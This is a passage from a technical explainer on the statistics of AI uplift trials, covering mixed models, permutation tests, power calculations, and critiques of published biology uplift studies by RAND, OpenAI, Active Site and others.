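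Simulation can show whether a simplified model is safe, but only if the simulated data contain the variation that the model leaves out. *The pleasure of effort* removed a random slope, replaced the outcome with random numbers 5,000 times, and found false-positive rates of 5% to 6%. The effect did not vary in those random numbers, so omitting the slope could not raise the false-positive rate in this test. A proper check for an uplift study would simulate an AI that helps on some tasks and hinders on others, with an average effect of zero.

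A model can also converge but estimate a variance as exactly zero, or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1, which is often called a singular fit. If the estimated variance of the task-specific AI effect is zero, the interval is too narrow for a claim about new tasks. Replacing a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero in the Obuchowski-Rockette method causes the same problem.

Tasks that nobody passes cause a different problem. If the analyst treats tasks as fixed effects, the estimated difficulty of such a task grows without limit, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, and its standard error becomes enormous. If people in only one arm pass a task, the same happens to the estimated AI effect for that task. A task that nobody passes in either arm provides almost no information about the odds ratio, but it suggests that the uplift in percentage points is small. If AI adds 10 points on each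 of four tasks and nobody passes the fifth, the average gain is 8 points, but an analyst who drops the fifth task will report 10.

When a study has ten or fewer participants, the software may give no warning, even though it estimates the spread between participants from only a few people and often treats that estimate as exact when calculating P values. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants, so this isn't rare.

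### Choosing a remedy

| Method | What it estimates or tests | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model with weak priors | Conditional effect, which the analyst can convert to a population average | Zero variances, tasks nobody passes | The prior influences the answer when there are few tasks |
| Cluster-robust standard errors | Population-average effect on these tasks | Mixed models that don't converge | Intervals too narrow with few participants, unless corrected |
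| Generalised estimating equations | Population-average effect on these tasks | The same, and risk ratios | The same |
| Permutation | Whether AI had any effect on these results | Very few participants | No conclusion about new tasks |

A prior specifies which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. A weak prior rules out only extreme values, such as AI multiplying the odds by a million. This keeps the estimate finite for a task that nobody passed. A weak prior also allows a range of values for the variance of AI's effect across tasks, instead of a single estimate of zero, so the interval allows for some variation. But weak priors can't supply missing information, and Bates and colleagues found that overly complex models fail even with them. With five tasks, an analyst should report the result under several priors for how much the effect varies across tasks.

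An analyst can also leave the participant term out of the model and account for the correlation with cluster-robust standard errors. The analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression, adds up the prediction errors for each participant, and calculates the standard error from how much these totals vary. This allows for any pattern of correlation among a person's results. With few participants, the method needs a correction because it underestimates the variance. In a trial with equal arms and five people in each, the uncorrected variance is 20% too small. Using it with the normal distribution gives a false-positive rate of about 12% for a nominal 5% test, if participants' averages roughly follow a bell curve. With 20 people per arm, the rate is about 6%. The simplest correction scales the variance up and uses a t distribution. When the analysis compares average scores, this is the same as a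 t-test on one average per participant.

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) use the same kind of standard error but add a working guess about how a participant's results are correlated, which can improve precision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used GEE in a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic an AI tool that warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians then rated a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

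The main tests treated visits as independent, although 106 clinicians handled all of them. A second analysis used generalised estimating equations (GEE) to group the visits by clinician, adjusted for clinic and patient characteristics, and estimated risk ratios directly rather than odds ratios. The estimated reduction in treatment errors barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.2%, while the reduction in history-taking errors fell from 31.8% to 25.3%. The reduction in errors in choosing tests went from 10.3% to 9.8% and was no longer statistically significant.

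Switching methods when a model fails can change what the result means. Zhang and colleagues used GEE and other regressions as fallbacks for logistic mixed models when they analysed the text of participants' answers. Each choice is reasonable, but logistic mixed models give conditional odds ratios and GEE gives population-average ones, so readers may wrongly compare the two if they appear in the same table. Converting every result to success rates solves this problem.

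A permutation test relies on the random assignment itself. The analyst shuffles the arm labels, recalculates the difference between arms, and repeats this thousands of times. The P value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. All of a participant's results move together, so their correlation needs no model. The shuffling must copy the original randomisation:

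- Hong and colleagues randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions of the Active Site trial, so labels should move only within a session.
- Huang and colleagues randomised teams, so a whole team should change label together.
- In METR's 2025 trial a coin flip decided the condition for each task, so the shuffling should repeat those flips for each developer's tasks.

With ten participants, five per arm, there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest two-sided P value a permutation test can give is 0.008. With six participants, three per arm, there are only 20 assignments and the smallest P value is 0.1, so the test could not find a significant effect however well the AI worked. A mixed model might still give P = 0.01 for such a study, but that value would come almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

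### Active Site's four Bayesian models

Hong and colleagues planned to test each task separately, but few participants completed the later ones. After the trial, the researchers fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks together. Two used only the number of successes for each task and arm. The other two used individual results and included a term for each participant's skill. In each pair, one model estimated the AI effect on each task independently, and the other was hierarchical, meaning it treated the five effects as draws from a common bell curve.

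The common curve leads to partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average. The weight on a task's own result is

task-specific effect variance / (task-specific effect variance + sampling variance of that task's result)

so noisy results move furthest. A simplified calculation from the published counts shows how it works. It assumes that the log odds ratios vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 and ignores the correlation between a person's results, so it doesn't reproduce Hong and colleagues' own estimates.

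| Task | Odds ratio from that task alone | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 1.44 |

The apparent harm in molecular cloning becomes a small benefit, because the result was noisy and the other four tasks suggested a benefit. This adjustment is sensible if the tasks are similar, but less so if cloning is different. Participants' transcripts suggest that it might be, since the AI models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

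Hong and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose among the four models. This method estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual results, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Participant-level, hierarchical | −309.0 |
| Participant-level, independent | −310.8 |
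| Task-level, hierarchical | −362.7 |
| Task-level, independent | −364.9 |

Adding participants' skill improved the score by about 54, which is strong evidence that people's results were correlated across tasks. The hierarchical structure improved it by only about 2, which is very weak evidence for partial pooling. The better reason to choose the hierarchical model is that an independent one can't predict the effect on a new task. Cross-validation didn't test such predictions, because it left out one result at a time and the model was always fitted to other people's attempts at the same task. Testing them would mean leaving out a whole task and predicting it from the other four.

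For the core sequence of three tasks, the chosen model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) in the raw data. The model moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1 and narrowed the interval by using the many successes at single tasks, whereas the raw comparison relied on the nine people who completed all three. This gain depends on the AI effects being similar across tasks and on skill being the only link between a person's results. But participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, which also linked their results.

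The earlier figure of 1.42 for a "typical" task (0.74 to 2.62) comes from using this model to simulate new participants attempting a new task. It is a ratio of simulated success rates, so it can be read directly as 1.42 times as many successes. Under the model, the probability that AI helps on such a task is 85.5%.

The simplified calculation shows how much the range for a new task depends on the variation between tasks.

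| Assumed standard deviation of the log odds ratio between tasks | 95% range for the odds ratio on a new task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 to 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 to 5.3 |

A standard deviation of 0.6 is near the top of the range the five results allow. Hong and colleagues' model averages over many such values, weighting them by the prior and the data, and with only five tasks the prior has a lot of influence. Their estimate is reasonable evidence of a modest average benefit on the tasks they used, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that AI could more than triple the success rate on some other laboratory task.

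They also fitted a separate model to the furthest step each person reached in each task. This model gets information even from a task that hardly anyone finishes, but it assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. In molecular cloning, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio averages over this reversal, which matters because an attacker needs the finished product.

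### When to prefer each approach

For average scores on a complete grid, a linear mixed model with the same random effects gives the same test statistic as DBM or Obuchowski-Rockette if no variance estimate is zero. P values can still differ because software packages calculate degrees of freedom differently. A logistic model usually leads to similar conclusions if most success rates are between about 20% and 80%.

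Outside that range, the two approaches can give different answers about whether the AI effect varies. If AI doubles the odds of success on every task, the success rate rises by 4.5 percentage points on a task where 5% of people succeed unaided and by 16.7 points on one where half do. The effect is then the same for both tasks in the logistic model but varies a lot in an analysis of percentages. Either scale is valid, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

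| Study | Preferred analysis |
|---|---|
| Complete grid, moderate success rates, result in percentage points | Radiology methods, or a t-test on participants' averages if the tasks are fixed |
| AUC as the outcome | Radiology methods |
| Very low or very high success rates | Logistic mixed model, converted to success rates |
| Different people attempt different tasks, or graders and sites also vary | Mixed model with a term for each source of variation |
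| Adjustment for experience or other characteristics | Mixed model, or GEE if the tasks are fixed |
| Ten or fewer participants or teams | Permutation test, with a mixed model only as a supplement |
| Fewer than about ten tasks | Any suitable method with tasks fixed, plus intervals under several assumed values for the task-specific effect variance |

The protocol should name the main model, the order in which the analyst will simplify it, and the method that will replace it if it still fails.

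## Working out how many participants and tasks are needed

The variance formulas for the different designs also work in advance. Once researchers have put a value on each variance, they can calculate how small an effect a planned study could detect. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the smallest effect that would change a decision.
2. Set a value for each variance, ideally from a pilot study.
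3. Compute the minimum detectable effect for several numbers of participants and tasks.
4. Simulate the whole study, including dropout and anything else the formulas leave out.
5. Repeat with pessimistic values.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. In a large study, it is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and if the true effect were that size, half of all estimates would fall short. The true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of estimates to be significant.

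### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

In radiology, Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to start from the smallest clinically important difference, work out the sample it requires, and compromise only if they can't afford that sample. They give the example of a researcher who cares about a difference of 0.03 in AUC but plans for 0.05 to save money. The study will then have less than 80% power to detect differences between 0.03 and 0.05, even though the researcher cares about them.

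The effect that matters in an uplift study is one that would make a developer add safeguards or delay a release, and that effect is often small in percentage points. If a developer would act when AI access raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 435 people per arm.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, call it bad practice to take the target effect size from published results, because journals favour significant results and a small study gets one only when its estimate is large. They also found that Cohen's d, the difference between conditions divided by a standard deviation, depends on how many responses are averaged for each person. In the experiment they used, 1,020 people responded to 420 words, and a related prompt sped up responses by about 16 milliseconds. When they averaged each person's times over 20 words,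 d was 0.19, and when they averaged over all 420, it was 0.87. The effect was the same, but averaging over more words removed more of the noise.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better benchmark. But the same gain gives a different d depending on how many tasks are averaged, so it is safer to state the target in points or success rates. In the earlier hypothetical study, participants differed with a standard deviation of 15 points and single scores had a residual standard deviation of 20 points. A gain of 10 points is a d of 0.4 for a single task but 0.6 for an average over eight tasks.

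An equivalence test meant to clear a model has to show that uplift is below a limit, say 10 points. If the true uplift is zero, this takes about as many people as detecting a 10-point effect. If the true uplift is 3 points, only 7 points separate it from the limit, and the study needs about twice as many.

### Why power levels off when tasks are few

Suppose a study has five tasks, and the true effect of AI varies across tasks of that kind with a standard deviation of 10 points. With unlimited participants, the study would measure the effect on these five tasks perfectly. The average over the five tasks would still differ from the average over all such tasks, with a standard error of 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × 4.5, or about 12.5 points.

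Even that is optimistic, because the analyst has to estimate the variation between tasks from only five values. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.8, and the minimum detectable effect rises to nearly 17 points. If AI really added 10 points on average, the study would have about 40% power no matter how many people it recruited.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd worked out this limit for psychology experiments in 2014. They showed that with too few items, no number of participants gives 80% power, and that the same is true with the roles reversed. The next table applies the formula for one arm per person to the hypothetical study, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the effect across tasks. It lists minimum detectable effects in points, calculated with the multiplier of 2.8, so the entries for five and eight tasks are somewhat too low.

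| Tasks | 40 people per arm | 80 per arm | 200 per arm | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

A study with 80 people and 16 tasks can detect a smaller effect than one with five tasks and any number of people. Even with unlimited participants, a study needs at least about 8 × (standard deviation across tasks / target effect)² tasks. If the standard deviation and the target effect are both 10 points, the minimum is eight tasks, or ten after allowing for the degrees of freedom. With the same standard deviation and a target of 5 points, it is more than 30. A real study has a limited number of participants, so it needs more tasks than this.

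The limit applies only when the conclusion covers new tasks, and matters only when the effect varies a lot between tasks. In the experiment with 420 words, the 16-millisecond effect had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 milliseconds between words. Brysbaert and Stevens found that 20 words gave almost 100% power with all 1,020 participants. Laboratory and hacking tasks are probably much less alike than words are.

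Researchers who reuse the same few tasks each time they repeat a study on a newer model can compare results across models, but they can't tell whether those results hold for other tasks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli (here, tasks) for a replication, and often more of them, so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original set.

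### Finding values for the variances

A pilot study is the best source, but it usually has too few tasks to show how much the effect varies between them, so planners will often have to rely on judgement to estimate that variation.

Hillis and Schartz describe a way to turn such a judgement into a variance for readers, and it works equally well for tasks. The planner asks experts for the range that would contain the true gains on 95% of tasks, and divides its width by 3.92 to get the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a range of about 39 points. If the average gain is 10, AI would make people about 10 points worse on some tasks and about 30 points better on others. Most biologists and security researchers could judge whether that range is plausible, but few could estimate a variance directly.

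Borrowing values from other studies is riskier. One input to the radiology calculation is the gap between two correlations, which reflects how much the benefit of a new imaging method varies between cases. In 20 earlier studies that Hillis and Schartz cite, all drawn from two datasets, this gap was never above 0.014. In Van Dyke's study of aortic tears, it was 0.131. Someone who planned that study using the earlier values would have recruited too few patients or readers.

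### Software for multi-reader studies

Hillis and Schartz's free program performs this calculation for studies analysed with the Obuchowski-Rockette or DBM method. It suits experiments in which people judge transcripts or code with and without AI help. The user enters the variances, covariances and number of cases from a pilot, along with the target effect and desired power. The program then lists the number of cases needed for each number of readers. It handles five designs, including one where each reader works in a single condition, but it compares only two conditions at a time.

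Their example uses Van Dyke's data as the pilot and aims to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC. When both readers and cases are treated as random, a study with five readers needs 213 cases, and one with six readers needs 170. With three readers, even 2,000 cases are too few. This is the same limit as before, except that here the readers are scarce.

Five readers need 126 cases if the conclusion covers only those readers, and 166 if it covers only the cases in the study. The number of cases still matters in the second situation because a reader's score is less noisy when it is based on more cases.

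The design also makes a large difference to the number of readers needed. Eight readers who each judge 134 cases in both conditions give 80% power. If each reader works in only one condition, reaching the same power takes 20 readers and 135 cases.

An oversight study can take its inputs from a small pilot in the same way. The program assumes that the full study has the same proportion of positive cases as the pilot. Its answer doesn't apply if, for example, half of the pilot transcripts were harmful but only a tenth of the transcripts in the full study will be.

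### Simulating the study

A researcher can estimate power by writing a program that simulates the study, using the assumed variances and a true effect of the target size. The program draws an ability for each participant and a difficulty and AI effect for each task, generates the scores, and runs the planned analysis. After a thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power to within about 2.5 percentage points. Running the program with an average effect of zero gives the false-positive rate.

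Simulation is slower than a formula but can include features that formulas omit, such as participants who drop out, control participants who secretly use AI, and tasks that can be done only after others. It also tests the formula's approximations. For 40 participants in the word experiment, Westfall, Kenny and Judd's method gave a requirement of 83 words, or about 96 after allowing for lost data. Brysbaert and Stevens repeatedly drew 40 participants and 100 words from the real data, simulated new results from each draw, and found only 70% power.

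Brysbaert and Stevens used simr, a free R package that takes a mixed model fitted to pilot data and simulates new studies from it, treating the pilot's estimates as true. When they fitted a model to a second, smaller experiment, the estimated variation in the effect between words was zero, so they dropped that term, which was reasonable for their purpose. In an uplift study with few tasks, an estimate of zero may well be due to chance in the pilot, and a simulation based on it would show no limit on the power that adding participants could achieve. The planner should replace the zero with a plausible value before running the simulation.

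### How Active Site arrived at 75 people per arm

Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial around the share of people who would complete all three core tasks. They assumed a success rate for each task, based partly on pilot work.

| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
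| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If success at each task were unrelated to success at the others, 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13.0%, of the internet arm would complete all three. But Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. For two tasks with success rates p and q and correlation r, the chance of succeeding at both is

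p × q + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

This gives 0.223 + 0.40 × 0.246, or 32.1%, for the two tasks in the internet arm. Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives the published 18.8%. The same calculation for the AI arm gives 39.4%, slightly below the published 40.4%.

The planned test was a one-sided z-test comparing two proportions at the 5% level. It needs 75 people per arm for 90% power to distinguish 18.8% from 40.4%, as Hong and colleagues calculated. If the higher proportion were 39.4%, it would need 82 per arm.

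Correlation between a person's results on different tasks usually makes a study less precise. In this trial, however, it made a difference between arms look easier to detect. With correlation, people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at all of them, and when more people complete every task, the difference between arms can be larger.

The assumed rates also conflict with the rule that participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. If 63% of the AI arm produced a virus, at least 63% must have succeeded at cell culture, but the plan assumed 58%. The virus figures would make sense as success rates among people who had passed cell culture, but then the prerequisite already links the two tasks, and the extra correlation counts that link twice. On that reading, the completion rates would be 13.0% and 31.2%, and the trial would need 88 people per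 arm. A simulation that followed participants through the tasks in order would have exposed the conflict.

### What the low completion rate did to the trial's power

The assumptions were about right for cell culture in the internet arm, but far too high for cloning and virus production. The error for cloning mattered most because Hong and colleagues had expected the largest benefit from AI there, 27 points, but the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm.

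At the internet arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success raises the rate only to 12.3%, and tripling them raises it to 17.4%. Besides the 36% power for the doubling, Hong and colleagues estimate 73% for the tripling. (Power computed after the fact has its own problems as a way to read null results.)

These figures are roughly what the original z-test would have achieved. Before seeing which arm was which, Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's exact test, because the z-test relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the rate usually can't equal exactly 5% because the number of successes is always a whole number. If the completion rate were 6.6% in both arms of this trial, the test's false-positive rate would be only about 2%.

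This caution reduces power. With 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other, an exact calculation gives 24% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 59% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The internet arm had five completers, so the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, but it had four. The study would have needed about 350 people per arm for 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

More cautious assumptions were available before the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey's forecast was completion rates of 12% and 27%. These rates were also too optimistic, but planning around them would have required a larger trial. The next table shows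 the numbers needed for the original z-test with 90% power.

| Assumption | Internet | AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Same task rates, no added correlation | 13.0% | 31.2% | 88 |
| Forecasters' predictions | 12.0% | 27.0% | 118 |
| Actual internet rate, the plan's odds ratio of 2.9 | 6.6% | 17.1% | 160 |
| Actual internet rate, odds ratio of 2 | 6.6% | 12.3% | 440 |

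A planner who made such a table in advance would have seen that the trial depended on a high completion rate. Choosing a different main outcome would probably have been more practical than recruiting 880 people.

### Comparing ways to gain power

The best way to lower the minimum detectable effect depends on which source of variation is largest. With the same variances as before, the hypothetical study with 40 people per arm and eight tasks has a minimum detectable effect of 14.4 points.

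| Change | Minimum detectable effect, points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Add a baseline test that correlates 0.7 with ability | 12.8 |
| Double the participants to 80 per arm | 12.3 |
| Double the tasks, with everyone doing all 16 | 12.1 |
| Use 32 tasks, with four groups doing eight each | 11.5 |
| Have everyone work in both arms | 11.3 |
| Have everyone work in both arms, and use 32 tasks in four groups | 7.3 |

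The last row shows the benefit of reducing both main sources of variation at once. Having each participant work in both arms removes most of the variation between people. Tasks then account for about three-quarters of the variation that remains, so adding tasks helps much more than it does when each participant works in only one arm.

Advice from other fields can mislead researchers planning uplift studies. *How Many Participants?* simulated reaction-time experiments and found that, for a fixed total number of trials, power was usually highest with many participants and few trials each. Those experiments can have thousands of trials per person, so participants are scarcer than trials, whereas most laboratory uplift studies are short of tasks.

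Extra tasks bring diminishing returns. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculated the sample needed to detect a 10% difference between two populations. The required sample fell from 450 people with one stimulus to 300 with two, but only to 205 with 16. The returns diminish because adding stimuli reduces the error in measuring each person but not the variation between people.

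Having each person work in both conditions reduces the number of participants needed, by an amount that depends on how closely a person's scores in the two conditions are correlated. Brysbaert and Stevens note that detecting a d of 0.4 takes 99 people in each of two groups, or 51 people who each work in both conditions. The figure of 51 assumes a correlation, r, of 0.5. *Chapter 4 Repeated Measures ANOVA* converts d to d / √[2(1 − r)] for a within-person comparison, so the study needs about 80 people if r is 0.2 and only about a dozen if r is 0.9. This design doesn't help with long tasks, because what people learn from the AI carries over to the other condition.

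**Baseline tests.** A test that participants take before random assignment can explain some of the differences between them. If test scores have a correlation of r with later ability, adjusting for them removes a share r² of the variance between participants. A short practical exercise might have a correlation of 0.7, which would remove about half of that variance. General tests predict ability less well. In Active Site's internet arm, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture with an odds ratio of 1.95. If that is the effect of one standard deviation on the test, the correlation is about 0.3, and adjusting for the scores would reduce the required sample by only about a tenth.

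When few participants finish a task, scoring how far they got can help more than any of the changes in the table. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about a third as many participants with a checkpoint that half the control arm reaches as with one that 6.6% reach. A scale that spreads participants evenly over five levels reduces the number needed by about another quarter, if AI multiplies the odds of reaching each level by the same factor.

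Checkpoints have to come early enough in a task to distinguish people who made good progress from those who barely started. Active Site registered a milestone for each task in advance, such as growing one generation of cells instead of three, or making one correct plasmid (a ring of DNA) instead of two. The AI arm reached the milestone more often in every task except virus production. But Hong and colleagues found that the milestones came too late in the procedure to make this distinction, so they later divided the tasks into 22 steps.

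A partial score also measures something slightly different from whether people finish. Getting further with cloning matters for risk only if it makes a finished product more likely, now or after more practice. A trial can use the partial score as its main outcome to gain statistical power, but it should still report how many people finished.

A larger pilot adds no power to the main trial, but it can prevent a bad plan. If two of ten pilot participants complete a sequence, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3% to 56%, which is too wide for planning. With eight of 40, it runs from about 9% to 36%, and Active Site would at least have known to prepare for a completion rate half as high as expected. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest larger pilots or more time for participants. A pilot of the control arm alone is enough to estimate the baseline, and researchers can still change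 the tasks afterwards if they turn out too hard.

### The cost of a stricter significance threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a P value threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which also applies when researchers choose the sample size. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Researchers who follow them also report exact P values and describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better studies.

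Using a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 requires about 70% more participants at 80% power, because the multiplier for the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to 3.65 and the required sample grows with the square of that multiplier. The number per arm rises from 99 to about 170 for a d of 0.4, and from 175 to about 300 for a d of 0.3. If the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 55 people per arm, it would have 55% power to detect a d of 0.4 at the 0.05 threshold and 24% power at 0.005.

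The 70% figure holds only when participants are the main source of uncertainty. When tasks are few and the claim covers new tasks, the stricter threshold raises the minimum detectable effect far more than that figure implies, because very small P values are hard to reach with few degrees of freedom. In the example with five tasks and unlimited participants, the minimum rises from about 17 points to more than 30. With 20 tasks, it rises from 6.6 to about 9. A team that wants to meet the 0.005 threshold for a general claim should spend money on writing more tasks before recruiting more participants.

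## Biology uplift studies and what they could detect

Few biology uplift studies have had as many participants as these calculations require. Apart from Active Site's laboratory trial, most have compared arms of 3 to 25 people or teams. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each asked people to write plans with and without a language model. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on biology questions and computer-based tasks. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a ten-person laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Anthropic reports its own trials in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

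The table gives most minimum detectable effects in standard deviations (SD) of participants' scores, so that the studies can be compared. These figures assume a t-test on one score per person or team and treat the tasks as fixed. They use the t distribution because the usual multiplier of 2.8 is too low for samples this small.

| Study | Independent units | Tasks | Grading | Minimum detectable effect |
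|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 4 teams per arm | One plan per team | Expert panel | 2.4 SD |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 people per arm, in each of two groups | 5 | Experts | 0.8 SD in each group |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 5 people per arm | One laboratory procedure | Cell growth, then a chemical test | None, unless unaided success is rare |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 people in both arms, 47 in one arm each | 206 short questions, 4 long tasks | Answer keys and rubrics | Odds ratio of about 2 |
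| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per arm | One plan | Deloitte, with a rubric | 1.3 to 1.5 SD |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 people with AI, 6 without | One written protocol | 96-point rubric | 1.5 SD |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (chemistry) | 7 people with AI, 3 without | One plan | External experts | 2.2 SD |

An effect of 1.5 SD would lift an average participant above 93% of the control arm, and an effect of 2.4 SD above 99%. Supporting a claim about new tasks would require an even larger effect.

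### Written plans in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, compared 12 teams of three people (three more teams took part but were not in this comparison). Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, with a different model for each team. Experts scored how viable the teams' plans were. On average, teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

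With four teams in each arm, the 95% interval for either comparison extends about 1.7 SD on both sides of the estimate. Combining the two model arms gives eight teams against four, but the minimum detectable effect is still 1.9 SD. The null result therefore rules out only a very large benefit. The teams also used models with their normal safeguards and struggled with refusals, so the result is weak evidence about a model without safeguards.

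OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was much larger. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each attempted five tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. On a 10-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant.

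With 25 people per arm, the study had 80% power to detect a gain of 0.88 points only if the standard deviation of people's scores was below about 1.1 points. It also provides little evidence that experts benefit more than students. The minimum detectable difference between the two groups' gains is about 1.1 standard deviations, because comparing them combines the uncertainty from all four arms.

Critics mainly disputed OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons. A study that runs many tests will probably produce some false positives, so analysts often make each test stricter. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy across all tasks would have been significant if it had tested only that difference, without a correction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others objected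 that such a correction is a poor choice for a safety study, where missing a real effect is more dangerous than a false positive.

At this sample size, testing each of five tasks separately at the 1% level raises the minimum detectable effect on any one task from 0.8 to 1.0 SD. A single test of the average score needs no correction for multiple tests, and the average is also less noisy. If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.4, the average's standard deviation between people is 0.72 times that of a single task's score, so the test can detect a gain of about 0.6 of a single task's SD.

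Bonferroni's correction is also stricter than necessary when results are correlated. Five independent tests at the 1% level produce at least one false positive about 5% of the time, but five perfectly correlated tests do so only 1% of the time.

The critics were right that total accuracy is the natural measure of whether GPT-4 helps overall. OpenAI needed to correct for multiple comparisons to make claims about particular tasks. A test of total accuracy doesn't need that correction, but only if researchers specify the test in the protocol beforehand.

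### Ten people and 206 questions

Zhang and colleagues' study of 57 people combines two designs. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered short questions from six biology benchmarks over two months, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task in one arm.

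According to the published counts, ten people made 394 attempts at the 206 short questions, or about 39 each, with two people attempting most questions. About 15 people attempted each of the four long tasks, for a total of 60 attempts. The ten people therefore made about 87% of all the attempts.

Because the study used many questions, its result depends much less on a few lucky choices of task than the results of most uplift studies do. Each of the ten people worked in both arms, so differences in their general ability largely cancel. But most of the evidence for a claim about novices in general comes from only ten people.

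The allocation was also weaker than in a randomised trial. The ten people alternated between working with and without the AI in a fixed pattern, and what they learned from the AI could carry over into their unaided tasks. Only one person received each of the 18 questions from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, so differences in difficulty between questions do not cancel out on that benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is 69 out of 77, but the whole study had only 57 people. Every proportion in the same table corresponds to a whole number out of 77 for the AI condition and out of 68 for the control condition. The units are probably combinations of a person and a benchmark rather than people or attempts, in which case the ten people who answered the short questions count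 several times each. The finding may well be right, but its effective sample is much smaller than 77.

### "4.16× more accurate"

The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, because the paper labels its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of 18%, which is 3.6 times 5%. The ends of the interval give success rates of about 12% and 27%.

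The two ratios are fairly close here only because unaided success was rare. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and Active Site's, repeats the headline's wording, describing the novices as "roughly 4x more accurate".

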